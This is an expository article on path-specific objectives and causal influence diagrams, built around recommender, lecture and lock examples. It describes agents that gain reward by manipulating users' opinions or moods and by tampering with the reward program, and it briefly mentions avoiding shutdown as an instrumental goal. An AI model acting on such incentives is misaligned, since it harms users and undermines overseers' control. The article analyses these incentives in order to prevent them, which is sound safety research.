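# Path-specific objectives and causal influence diagrams for ruling out harmful routes to reward

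## The problem of harmful routes and the causal tools it needs

A path-specific objective is a goal for an artificial agent that counts only some of the ways the agent's action can affect its reward. AI safety researchers proposed it for cases where the reward measures roughly the right thing but an agent can raise it by harmful means, such as changing what a person believes, endangering a bystander, or interfering with the mechanism that computes the reward. A route is a chain of cause and effect from the agent's action to its reward or to some other outcome. Researchers use causal models to work out which routes exist and what would happen if one of them carried no effect. They mainly draw these models as causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark which variables are the agent's decisions and which are its goals.

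Content recommendation is the usual example of a harmful route to reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes an algorithm that picks a series of posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but posts can also change the user's opinions. Someone who has read polarising posts for a month may click more predictably, which earns the algorithm more reward. One route therefore runs directly from post to click and another runs through the user's opinions, and a click earns the same reward on either. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on what such a system does to a user's brain: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

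It is less clear how much deployed recommenders gain in this way. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lists undesired changes in users' preferences as a negative effect of relying on recommenders, and models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their tastes. Direct measurements are scarcer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose design assumes that recommendations change users over time. One correction to its training nearly tripled nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, and a further correction raised watch time by 0.85 percent, but the engineers did not isolate how much of the gain, if any, came from changing users. The case for closing the route therefore rests mostly on the incentive that maximising clicks would give a sufficiently capable agent.

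Penalizing an agent when a user's tastes change for the worse requires someone to specify which tastes are worse. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this an unenviable task because there may be no defensible ranking of political views or preferences, or it may be unethical to codify one, and because even where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it. Leaving tastes out of the reward does not solve the problem either. An agent rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks.

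A designer could instead penalise all preference change. This avoids the ranking but also penalises changes that users want, such as when a listener discovers jazz through a recommendation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and proposes limiting its size and speed. The method compares the user's preferences with those that would have developed under a reference policy, and caps both the total divergence over a period and the divergence in any single step. Someone must still choose the reference policy, the measure of divergence and both caps, and the right reference policy varies with cultural and developmental context. The system can also still gain reward by manipulating users within the caps.

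Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the reward gained by changing the user's tastes, without ranking those tastes. To do this, they need to know how much reward a post would have earned if it had affected the user's clicks in every way except by changing the user's opinions.

### Graphs, models and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) takes an example from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation underlies this literature. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. The arrows have a direction because changing a variable from outside can affect only the variables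 downstream of it. Hearing the alarm is evidence of a burglary, but setting it off with the test button does not cause one.

The graph leaves open how strong each influence is. A structural causal model fills this in. It gives every variable $V$ a function that computes its value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph, $\mathrm{Pa}_V$) and from a random input of its own, $\varepsilon_V$:

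$$V = f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V, \varepsilon_V)$$

The model also specifies a probability distribution for the random inputs, which are independent of one another. These inputs represent everything the graph omits and are the model's only source of randomness. Once their values are set, everything else in the model can be calculated. This makes it possible to compare two courses of action for the same person on the same day by keeping the random inputs fixed, changing the action, and computing again.

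Changing the action is an intervention, written $do(X=x)$. It replaces the function that normally determines $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The value that another variable $Y$ takes in the altered model is its potential response, written $Y_x$.

### A lecture put online

Carey and colleagues explain these ideas with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online. The recording affects test scores directly, and it also affects attendance, which affects scores in turn. Some made-up numbers show how the effects separate. Let $L=1$ if the lecture goes online and $L=0$ if it does not. Let $A$ be a student's attendance and $T$ the test score, with

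$$A = 1 - L, \qquad T = 40 + 30A + 20L$$

Ignoring the random inputs for now, the student attends if there is no recording and scores $40+30=70$. If there is a recording, she stays at home and scores $40+20=60$. The total effect of the recording on her score is therefore −10.

To find out how much of this comes through attendance, we combine the two situations. We first run the model with no recording, which gives an attendance of 1. We then run it with the recording available, but calculate the score using the attendance from the first run. The result is $40+30+20=90$, which is 20 points above the original 70, so the direct effect of going online is +20. To find the effect through attendance, we keep the lecture offline but set the student's attendance to 0, the value it would have had with the lecture online. She scores 40, which is 30 points below the original 70, so the effect through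 attendance is −30.

| | Attendance as if offline ($A=1$) | Attendance as if online ($A=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture offline ($L=0$) | 70 | 40 |
| Lecture online ($L=1$) | 90 | 60 |

The 90 and the 40 are nested potential responses, meaning values an outcome would take if one variable were set to what it would have been under a different action and everything else ran as usual. Carey and colleagues write $T_{A_l}$ for the score $T$ given the attendance $A$ that would have followed from the choice $l$. The lecturer can observe the 70 or the 60 just by choosing whether to upload, but the 90 and the 40 are calculated from the model, so their accuracy depends on its equations.

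Random inputs matter when students differ. Suppose one student in ten is ill on the day and would miss the lecture anyway. Write $A = (1-L)\,\varepsilon_A$, where the random input $\varepsilon_A$ is 0 for ill students and 1 for everyone else. An ill student scores 40 without the recording and 60 with it, and none of this gain of 20 comes through attendance. Averaged over the class, the direct effect is still +20, the effect through attendance shrinks to −27, and the total effect is −7.

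The ill student also shows why blocking a route differs from holding a variable fixed. If we set everyone's attendance to 1, even the ill students attend. The nested response gives each student the attendance they would have had with no recording, so the healthy come and the ill stay at home. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) makes the same point about a drug that causes headaches. To learn whether the drug would still work without this side effect, its manufacturer should switch off only the path from drug to headache, since patients also get headaches for other reasons. Likewise, if we block a recommender's opinion route, users' opinions still change because they talk to friends and read the news.

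In the lecture example the parts add up, 20 − 30 = −10, but only because the equations are linear. Suppose the recording is worth more to students who were in the room, so that for a healthy student $T = 40 + 30A + 20L + 10AL$. The offline and online scores are still 70 and 60. With the recording and offline attendance the student now scores 100, so the direct effect is +30. The effect through attendance is still −30, and the sum is 0 where the total is −10. Pearl proves the relation that does hold in general:

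$$\text{total}(0 \to 1) = \text{direct}(0 \to 1) - \text{indirect}(1 \to 0)$$

The last term starts from the online lecture and changes only attendance back to its offline value, which raises the score from 60 to 100. This gives 30 − 40 = −10, as expected. The size of the effect along a route can therefore depend on which action we start from, so choosing that action is part of designing an objective in these terms.

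The recommender example has the same causal structure as the lecture example. In *Agent Incentives*, $D$ is the post, $O$ is the user's opinion and $U$ is the number of clicks. $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the default post would get if a different post $d$ had shaped the user's opinion. If $U_{O_d}$ differs from the ordinary $U$, the post affects the reward partly through the user's opinion.

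### Before the action and after it

These tools help answer two questions. The first, which arises before the agent acts, is which routes its objective makes worth using. Answering it requires knowing the causal graph and the objective, but nothing about the agent's internals beyond the assumption that it is good at getting reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that we cannot infer most kinds of incentive without a causal model of the environment. The central concept is the instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable when its influence on that variable changes the utility its optimal policies obtain. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, which seems right because it identifies the incentives a system already has, while a path-specific objective is an attempt to change them.

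The other question arises afterwards, and is whether a particular action caused a particular harm. Suppose the pass mark is 65, the lecture has gone online, and two students have scored 60 under the original linear equation. The healthy student would have scored 70 without the recording, so the upload made her fail. The ill student would have scored 40, so he fails either way and is 20 points better off. The upload therefore harmed only the healthy student, although both have the same score. Formal definitions of actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case, refine this comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the action, for situations in which it misleads.

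Whether an agent has an incentive to cause an effect and whether it actually causes that effect are separate questions. A lecturer who receives a bonus for every recording she uploads, regardless of scores, has no incentive to empty the hall, because attendance lies on no route to her bonus. But when she uploads the lecture, the hall still empties and the healthy student fails. Conversely, a recommender may have an incentive to change a user's opinions but fail to do so because the user is stubborn.

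### Where the tools came from

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people and firms choose under uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the diagrams' invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, sees a substantial impact on early AI research. Pearl, in his retrospective *Influence Diagrams*, sees only a mild impact on automated reasoning. He explains that the original diagrams lacked formal underpinnings, for instance for encoding which variables are independent of which, so researchers focused instead on Bayesian networks, which had them from the start.

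Influence diagrams do not in general have a causal meaning. Pearl's causal models provided one, along with interventions and counterfactuals, and several researchers combined the two frameworks well before AI safety researchers took an interest. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter developed a partly causal form in the 1990s, and in 2002 Philip Dawid proposed a model very close to the one now in use. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's approach and game theory, in diagrams with several agents.

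The safety work dates from 2019, when Everitt and colleagues required every arrow in the diagram to be causal and used the result to work out what a trained system has reason to observe and to control. Influence diagrams had been used to advise decision-makers, and this work used them to predict what a decision-maker would do. The first definition of control was too broad. Carey and colleagues pointed out the next year that it gave a chess program an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if no move could bring that about. They replaced it with a definition that uses nested potential responses to count only what the agent can influence through its own decision. *Agent Incentives* merged the two lines of work in 2021, and the paper on path-specific objectives followed in 2022. Researchers have since used the framework to define honesty, deception and manipulation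 in AI systems, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

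## How a causal influence diagram shows what an agent has reason to control

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Decision nodes are the variables the agent chooses, utility nodes are the variables it tries to maximize, and all other nodes are ordinary variables. Diagrams usually show decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes before choosing, and every other arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. No arrow leaves a utility node.

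In Carey and colleagues' larger version of the lecture example, the lecturer decides whether to put the lecture online, and her utility is the students' test scores. Attendance lies between her decision and the scores, and it also depends on how many students are ill and how many are graduate students. She knows the number of graduate students in advance, so an arrow runs from that number to her decision, but she cannot know who will be ill on the day. She has also read the reviews of her latest paper, so an arrow runs from the reviews to her decision, even though they have nothing to do with the test.

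In the recommender's diagram, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts can affect clicks through the user's opinions. Her opinions after seeing the posts also depend on what she thought before, so the diagram has separate nodes for her original and influenced opinions.

### Choosing a policy completes the model

The diagram shows only which variables affect which. A structural causal influence model adds the functions and random inputs, just as a structural causal model does for an ordinary causal graph, except that it leaves the decisions without functions. Supplying these is the agent's task. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns whatever the agent observes, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$, and a random input into a decision:

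$$D = \pi(\mathrm{Pa}_D, \varepsilon_D)$$

The random input lets the agent randomise, for example by showing a political post to one user in ten. Once we insert a policy, every variable has a function, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model. We can then intervene on it, compute potential responses as before, and calculate the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$, where $U$ is the sum of the utility nodes. An optimal policy maximises this expectation.

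Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses this step to explain why the diagram counts as causal. Whichever policy we insert, the arrows match the direct causes in the resulting model. Traditional influence diagrams don't have to meet this standard, and Everitt and colleagues show that the difference matters for incentives. Suppose users always adopt the opinion a post expresses and then click according to that opinion. The correct diagram has one arrow from post to opinion and another from opinion to click. Because post and opinion always agree, a diagram that replaces the second arrow with one from post to click fits the same data under every policy, and it counts as a causal influence diagram under older definitions. But it wrongly implies that a user would click just as before if her friends had changed her mind, and that the recommender has nothing to gain from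 changing opinions.

### When influence over a variable matters to the agent

Suppose a recommender can show either neutral or inflaming posts. Neutral posts leave users calm and inflaming posts make them angry. A calm user clicks with probability 0.3 and an angry user with probability 0.7, whichever kind of post is on the screen. The only optimal policy is to always show inflaming posts, which gives a click rate of 0.7.

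To see how much of this comes through opinions, we run the model again with inflaming posts but give users the opinions they would have had after neutral ones. The click rate falls to 0.3. The recommender's whole gain of 0.4 therefore comes from its influence on opinions, so it has an instrumental control incentive on them. The term "instrumental" comes from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Common examples in AI safety are acquiring computing resources and avoiding shutdown.

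In general, an agent with a single decision has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some set of observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that occurs with positive probability, and some alternative decision $d$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent can expect from its optimal policy, given what it has observed. The left-hand side is the utility it could expect if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent could choose its influence on $X$ separately from its other effects. The incentive is present if that separate choice would change the agent's expected utility.

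The observations matter because effects that cancel on average may not cancel for a particular user. In a modified version of the example, calm users click on inflaming posts with probability 0.7 and on neutral ones with probability 0.3. Anger raises the probability of clicking on inflaming posts to 0.9 for half of the users and lowers it to 0.5 for the other half. A recommender that cannot tell the two groups apart gets an average click rate of 0.7 on inflaming posts whether or not the posts make users angry, so it has no incentive to control their opinions. If it gains access to data that distinguish the groups, it does have this incentive, even though the routes from posts to clicks are the same, because keeping the first group calm would cut their click rate from 0.9 to 0.7.

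The definition also requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy. Suppose the recommender in the first example can also show a cat video that does not change opinions and has a click rate of 0.7 among both calm and angry users. Always showing the cat video is then optimal, and opinions do not affect clicks under that policy, so the incentive is absent. But showing inflaming posts is equally good, so the recommender may still do it. If the cat video's click rate falls to 0.69, showing inflaming posts is again the only optimal choice and the incentive returns.

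The formula has an inequality sign, rather than a requirement that the agent benefit, because an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its current influence on that variable lowers its utility. Suppose the test score in the lecture example is $40 + 10A + 20L$, where $A$ is attendance and $L$ is 1 if the lecture is online. A healthy student then scores 50 with the lecture offline and 60 with it online, so the lecturer should upload it. If the student attended as though there were no recording, the score would be 70. The upload's effect on attendance therefore lowers the score by 10 points, but the lecturer still has an instrumental control incentive on attendance because that effect changes her utility.

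Carey extends the definition from single variables to sets, which matters when one variable can stand in for another. Suppose inflaming posts change both a user's opinions and her mood, and either change is enough to raise the click rate from 0.3 to 0.7. Restoring only her opinions or only her mood leaves the rate at 0.7, so the recommender has no incentive on either variable by itself. It does have an incentive on the pair, because restoring both returns the rate to 0.3. A designer who computed incentives one variable at a time would miss this.

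The definition leaves out side effects, such as a lecture hall emptying because the lecturer puts material online to earn a bonus for each upload. Carey covers such cases with a separate concept, the impact incentive.

### How this differs from value of control

Decision analysts had an older concept for variables that are worth controlling. A variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could obtain more utility by choosing the function $g$ that determines $X$, as well as choosing its own policy:

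$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

Carey illustrates the idea with a player who earns 1 for correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 0.5. If she could set the coin, she would always make it land heads, guess heads and earn 1, so the value of controlling it is 0.5. But her guess doesn't affect the coin, so she has no instrumental control incentive on it.

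The same is true of a user's original opinions. Suppose half of a recommender's users arrive with opinions so settled that no post can make them angry. Even if the recommender shows only inflaming posts, its click rate is 0.5, the average of 0.3 and 0.7. If it could make every new user persuadable, the rate would rise to 0.7, so original opinions have a value of control of 0.2. But users formed those opinions before they saw any posts, so the recommender cannot change them. Their value of control therefore gives no reason to expect it to manipulate anyone.

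Value of control can also be zero where the instrumental control incentive is strong. In the first recommender example, inflammatory posts made every user angry, which is the best outcome for clicks. Letting the recommender set opinions directly would add nothing, so the value of control is zero, even though all of the recommender's gain came from changing opinions. The instrumental control incentive matters more for predicting manipulation because it depends on the influence an agent already has, whereas value of control measures what the agent would gain from more control over a variable.

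### The graphical criterion

Working out whether the incentive is present requires the model's functions, which designers rarely know. They are more likely to know the arrows, and these are enough to rule some incentives out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$:

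$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

Each dashed arrow stands for a chain of forward-pointing arrows. The chain may have length zero, so the utility itself counts as lying on the path. In the lecture diagram, attendance and test scores are on such a path, but illness and the number of graduate students are not, because uploading the lecture cannot change them. In the recommender's diagram, influenced opinions and clicks meet the criterion. The designers want the recommender to have an incentive to control clicks, since without it the recommender would have no reason to choose posts that users like.

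A variable $X$ passes the test for value of control if a directed path runs from $X$ to a utility after we delete the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help the agent choose. The path need not start at the decision. Without the deletion, the lecturer's paper reviews would pass the test, even though they affect her scores only if she lets them affect her decision, which she has no reason to do. A user's original opinions pass this test but fail the one for an instrumental control incentive. Any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the test for value of control, but in a particular model either the incentive or value of control may be present without the other, as the examples above show.

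The first half of the proof shows that if no path from the decision to a utility passes through $X$, there is no incentive to control $X$. Without such a path, either the decision does not affect $X$ or $X$ does not affect any utility. In the first case, $X_d$ equals $X$ for every decision $d$ and every setting of the random inputs, so setting $X$ to $X_d$ changes nothing. In the second, $X$ may change, but this does not affect any utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every setting of the random inputs, so their expected values are equal. This holds for any functions that fit the diagram.

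The second half shows that if there is a path, some model with that diagram contains the incentive. The proof constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ is instead set to 0, the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the variables after $X$ copy that 0 and the utility falls from 1 to 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

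This is why the criterion can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Without a path, no choice of functions can produce an incentive. If there is a path, the proof guarantees an incentive only in the model it constructs, and the real functions may differ. The recommender that could not distinguish its two groups of users had a path through opinions but no incentive, because the effects of anger cancelled out. The same diagram also fits models in which the incentive is present, so no test based on the arrows alone could determine whether there is an incentive.

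Carey notes that researchers have not yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one. He suggests adapting an existing proof that variables connected in the relevant way in a causal graph are statistically dependent in almost all models. This seems promising, because the exceptions above depend on exact coincidences. If anger raised the first group's click rate to 0.91 instead of 0.9, the effects would no longer cancel and the incentive would appear, but it would amount to only half a percentage point of clicks. A proof that incentives are almost always present when a path exists would therefore be little help in judging whether they are large enough to worry about.

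The diagram does not show how strong each effect is. It is the same whether changing a user's opinions raises the click rate from 0.3 to 0.7 or only to 0.301. If the diagrams for two versions of a recommender both contain a path through opinions, the criterion does not help a designer choose the version with less to gain from manipulation. For that, she would need to estimate how strongly posts affect opinions and how strongly opinions affect clicks.

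The criterion also depends on the arrows being correct. Omitting an arrow is a more serious mistake than adding an unnecessary one. If the designer forgets that posts influence opinions, she will wrongly rule out an incentive to manipulate those opinions, whereas an unnecessary arrow leads at worst to a false alarm. Everitt and colleagues note that designers know some of the arrows because they choose what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for. Designers have less control over how users respond. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a fixed diagram.

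Carey thinks the criterion is most useful when experts know which variables affect which but not by how much. With plenty of experimental data, a designer could often measure the worrying behaviour directly and would not need the diagram.

Ruling out an incentive on one variable may also achieve little if another variable acts as its proxy. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive on the proxy may lead the agent to make the same decisions. A recommender might gain nothing from a user's political opinions themselves, but if it gains from keeping her angry, it may choose the same posts.

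When the criterion identifies a worrying path, it also shows where the designer could break it. The recommender's path has two links, from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. Carey and colleagues doubt that a designer can stop posts from influencing opinions, so they propose a reward that does not depend on the influenced opinions.

### Several decisions

A recommender usually makes many decisions, and what it gains from using one of them to influence a variable may depend on the others. Carey's example is a two-digit combination lock with the code 9, 9. The agent chooses the first digit and then the second, and earns 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the first digit is 9, the second must also be 9, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the agent has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whichever second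 digit it chooses.

Whether the second decision carries an incentive therefore depends on the policy for the first. Carey distinguishes four cases: the incentive is present under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. Each case implies the next. An optimal agent always enters 9 first, so the incentive on the second digit is present under every optimal policy, but not under every policy.

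The distinction matters for systems in training, which have not yet found an optimal policy. Suppose an untrained agent picks the first digit at random. It enters 9 one time in ten, so choosing 9 as the second digit earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for any other digit. The incentive is already present, and it grows as the agent learns the correct first digit.

The test for a single decision can still rule out all four cases. To apply it, we treat the other decisions as ordinary variables, keep their arrows, and look for a directed path from the remaining decision through $X$ to a utility. If there is none, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $X$ at that decision, whatever policy it follows elsewhere. This holds because a policy is a function. Once we fix the policies for the other decisions, those decisions behave like any other variables in the model, and the first half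 of the proof covers every possible function. Because the arrows remain, the test also detects routes through later decisions. For example, suppose Monday's post changes a user's opinions, and the recommender observes the change and picks Tuesday's post accordingly. The path from Monday's decision to Tuesday's clicks then runs through her opinions.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a training method of the same name, which rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval of it. The paper compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise its total reward over time. For the ordinary agent, paths run from each action through every later state of the environment to later rewards. Under MONA there are no such paths, so the criterion rules out an incentive to control later states. The theorem also states that the ordinary agent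 has a control incentive on every later state and reward, but the criterion establishes only that it may have one.

Other agents in the environment can undermine the test. Carey warns that if another agent observes the first agent's policy and responds strategically, the two policies may influence each other in ways the original diagram does not show. For example, people who write posts for a living may study which ones a recommender promotes and write angrier ones in response. The recommender's policy would then affect users through the writers' behaviour, even if the diagram had no arrow from its choice of posts to what people write. This could create an incentive that the single-agent criterion had ruled out. Carey leaves a full analysis of such cases to future work.

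## How a path-specific objective is built

Under a path-specific objective, the recommender's posts still affect opinions, but the score the agent maximises excludes the contribution of that effect. Farquhar and colleagues propose this for parts of the world they call "delicate", and whether the agent is safe depends on what those parts are like.

### Delicate state

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example.

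Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle. The first two are the problems with ranking users' tastes, which are that no defensible ranking exists and that people distrust the designers who would write one. The third is that designers may be unable to enforce the reward they want. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, a penalty for tampering does little, because an agent that tampers can also delete the penalty. The fourth is that influencing the state may be illegal. Designers can easily reward a trading agent for a higher share price, but an agent that deliberately moves the price may be guilty of market manipulation. The fifth is that designers may want to keep roles separate. For instance, if one system's performance score is an input to another system, the first should do its job without trying to move the score. The paper compares this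 to judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Only the first two reasons concern not knowing, or not being able to say, which values of the state are good. A better method of learning rewards from human feedback might help with the second, but it would not help with the trading agent, because its designers already know exactly which price they would like.

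Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state does not stop the agent from influencing it by accident. For the agent to be safe, the state must also be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which opens at once for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. Making a user type a repository's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't slow down an attacker, whereas a secret password would guard against both. Their method is for systems that are protected against accidents but not against attack.

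No manipulable state can be perfectly stable, because an agent with no interest in the state could in principle do whatever a manipulator does, for some other reason or by chance. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to establish it for each environment. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions, but this hypothesis can fail.

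### Delicate and robust state over time

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action $A_t$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a delicate part, $Z_t$, and the robust state, $S_t$, which is everything else. The designers are content to let the agent use the robust state. For example, a recommender's designers may know exactly how to price the bandwidth its videos consume, and can put that price in the reward.

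In the resulting diagram, the action and both parts of the current state can affect both parts of the next state, so the agent can affect the delicate state indirectly. Suppose a recommender makes a suggestion to a user on Monday and is rewarded only if she clicks on Wednesday. It can suggest an article, a podcast or a discussion group, and she always accepts. If it suggests the article, she clicks with probability 0.3. The podcast raises this to 0.45 by bringing her back to the site, and has no effect on her opinions. The discussion group also makes her visit more often, which adds 0.1 to the article's 0.3, but by Wednesday it has made her angry, which adds another 0.4. This brings the probability to 0.8, so a recommender that maximises clicks will suggest the group.

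Here the delicate state is the user's opinions, and the robust state includes her membership of the group. Monday's suggestion affects her opinions only indirectly, through her membership. A designer who blocked only direct influence on opinions would therefore not remove any of the gain from anger.

### Pearl's path-specific effect

To score the group fairly, we need its effect on clicks through every route except opinions. Pearl defined this kind of quantity in 2001 by selecting arrows in the causal diagram, because holding variables constant is not flexible enough. For example, holding the user's membership constant would also remove the extra visits, which the designers are happy to count.

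Start with a causal model, an action $x$, a reference action $\bar{x}$ to compare it with, and an outcome $Y$. Choose a set of arrows $G'$ that may carry the effect. Each variable $V$ now has two kinds of parent: those whose arrows into $V$ are in $G'$, written $\mathrm{Pa}_V(G')$, and the rest. We replace the function for $V$ with a new one:

$$f'_V = f_V\big(\mathrm{pa}_V(G'),\ \overline{\mathrm{pa}}_V,\ \varepsilon_V\big)$$

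Here $\mathrm{pa}_V(G')$ stands for the values that the first kind of parent takes in the new model. The second kind supply $\overline{\mathrm{pa}}_V$, the values they would have had in the original model under the reference action, with the same random inputs. The change of action therefore travels along the arrows in $G'$, while every other arrow transmits what it would have transmitted anyway. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model:

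$$SE_{G'}(x, \bar{x}; Y) = Y'_x - Y'_{\bar{x}}$$

where $Y'$ is the outcome computed with the new functions. Under the reference action itself, the two models agree, so $Y'_{\bar{x}}$ is just the ordinary $Y_{\bar{x}}$.

In the example, let the article be the reference action and let $G'$ contain every arrow except the one from membership to opinions. If the recommender suggests the group, the user joins, and her clicks are computed with her as a member. Her opinions are computed as if she had not joined, because $G'$ omits the arrow from membership to opinions. She is therefore calm in the modified model and clicks with probability 0.4. The path-specific effect is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, whereas the total effect is 0.5.

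This calculation gives Membership two values at once, one for each arrow that leaves it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls such a variable a recanting witness. When there is one, estimating the effect from data requires stronger assumptions than usual.

Pearl had in mind cases where someone might switch the route off. In one of his examples, a firm wants to know what a decision would be worth if it hid the decision from a competitor and so avoided the competitor's reaction. A recommender's designers cannot stop the discussion group from changing the user's opinions, but they use the same quantity to decide what the agent should be rewarded for.

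### From the effect to the objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn the effect into an objective by treating it as the utility of an action. The objective extends Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for an agent that maximises a quantity while ignoring its effect through some channel. Taylor mostly considered single decisions and did not separate out a robust state.

The designers first mark the delicate variables, $Z$. This is partly an ethical decision, and they need to include both a user's opinions and proxies for them, such as her mood.

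Next, they cut the arrows into $Z$ from the current action, from all later actions, and from the robust state at every step. They cut arrows in the sense of Pearl's definition, so the delicate variables still change over time in the modified model, as they would have under the default. They keep the arrows out of $Z$, so a user's opinions can still affect what she clicks on, and the recommender can still observe her current opinions and choose posts to suit them. Removing opinions from the model altogether would needlessly make the recommender worse at its job, since the designers object only to its gaining reward through changes it causes in those opinions.

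The designers then compute $Z$ under a default action, $\bar{a}$. In the example, the default is the article and the resulting $Z$ is a calm user. Choosing the default and estimating what would have followed from it are substantial problems. Later actions need values too, so the designers insert the policy $\pi$ that the agent currently expects to follow. This turns a problem with many decisions into one with a single decision.

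The agent now scores each candidate action $a$ by running the model forward with $Z$ fixed at its default values. Formally, the objective is

$$U^{G',\bar{a}}_{\pi,a} = SE_{G'}(a, \bar{a};\, U)$$

where $U$ is the total reward and the effect is computed in the model with $\pi$ inserted. Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. At the next step it repeats the procedure from wherever the world then stands.

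| Monday's suggestion | Actual click probability | Click probability with opinions as after the article | Path-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article (default) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Podcast | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Discussion group | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The recommender now suggests the podcast, which gives it a click probability of 0.45 instead of the 0.8 it could have had.

If the podcast raised the click probability only to 0.35, the group would again score highest, at 0.4. The recommender would suggest it because members visit more often, and the user would still end up angry. The objective removes one reason for suggesting the group, but the group can still score highest without that reason.

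The objective also removes reasons for caution. Consider the lecturer whose students score 70 if the lecture stays offline and 60 if it goes online. If she maximises test scores, she keeps it offline. If we declare attendance delicate, with staying offline as the default, she evaluates the upload as if the students would still attend. That gives a score of 90, so she puts the lecture online, the hall empties and the scores fall to 60. The new objective gave her no incentive to empty the hall, but it also removed her incentive to keep it full. Blocking a route makes sense only if the agent's use of that route is more likely to be harmful than helpful.

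### Why no incentive remains

The central formal result in the paper, Proposition 1, has two parts. The first is that the diagram with the arrows cut does not allow an instrumental control incentive on $Z$. The second is that the path-specific objective is equal to the ordinary utility with the default values of $Z$ filled in, apart from a constant:

$$U^{G',\bar{a}}_{\pi,a} = U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}} - U_{\pi,\,\bar{a}}$$

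The first part follows from the graphical criterion that Everitt and colleagues proved. Any path from the action to the delicate state $Z$ has to enter it by an arrow from an action or from the robust state, and the construction has cut all of these arrows. So no path runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, and the criterion rules out the incentive.

For the second part, Farquhar and colleagues apply Pearl's definition, which makes the objective the total effect of the action in the modified model. The agent's action cannot affect $Z$ in that model, so every delicate variable takes the value it would have had under $\bar{a}$, and every function that depends on $Z$ receives that value. The utility under action $a$ is therefore $U_{\pi,a,Z_{\bar{a}}}$. The definition then subtracts the utility under the default. That term has the same expected value for every action the agent considers,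 so it cannot change their ranking. Designers can therefore skip the subtraction and compute the reward with the delicate variables set to their values under $\bar{a}$.

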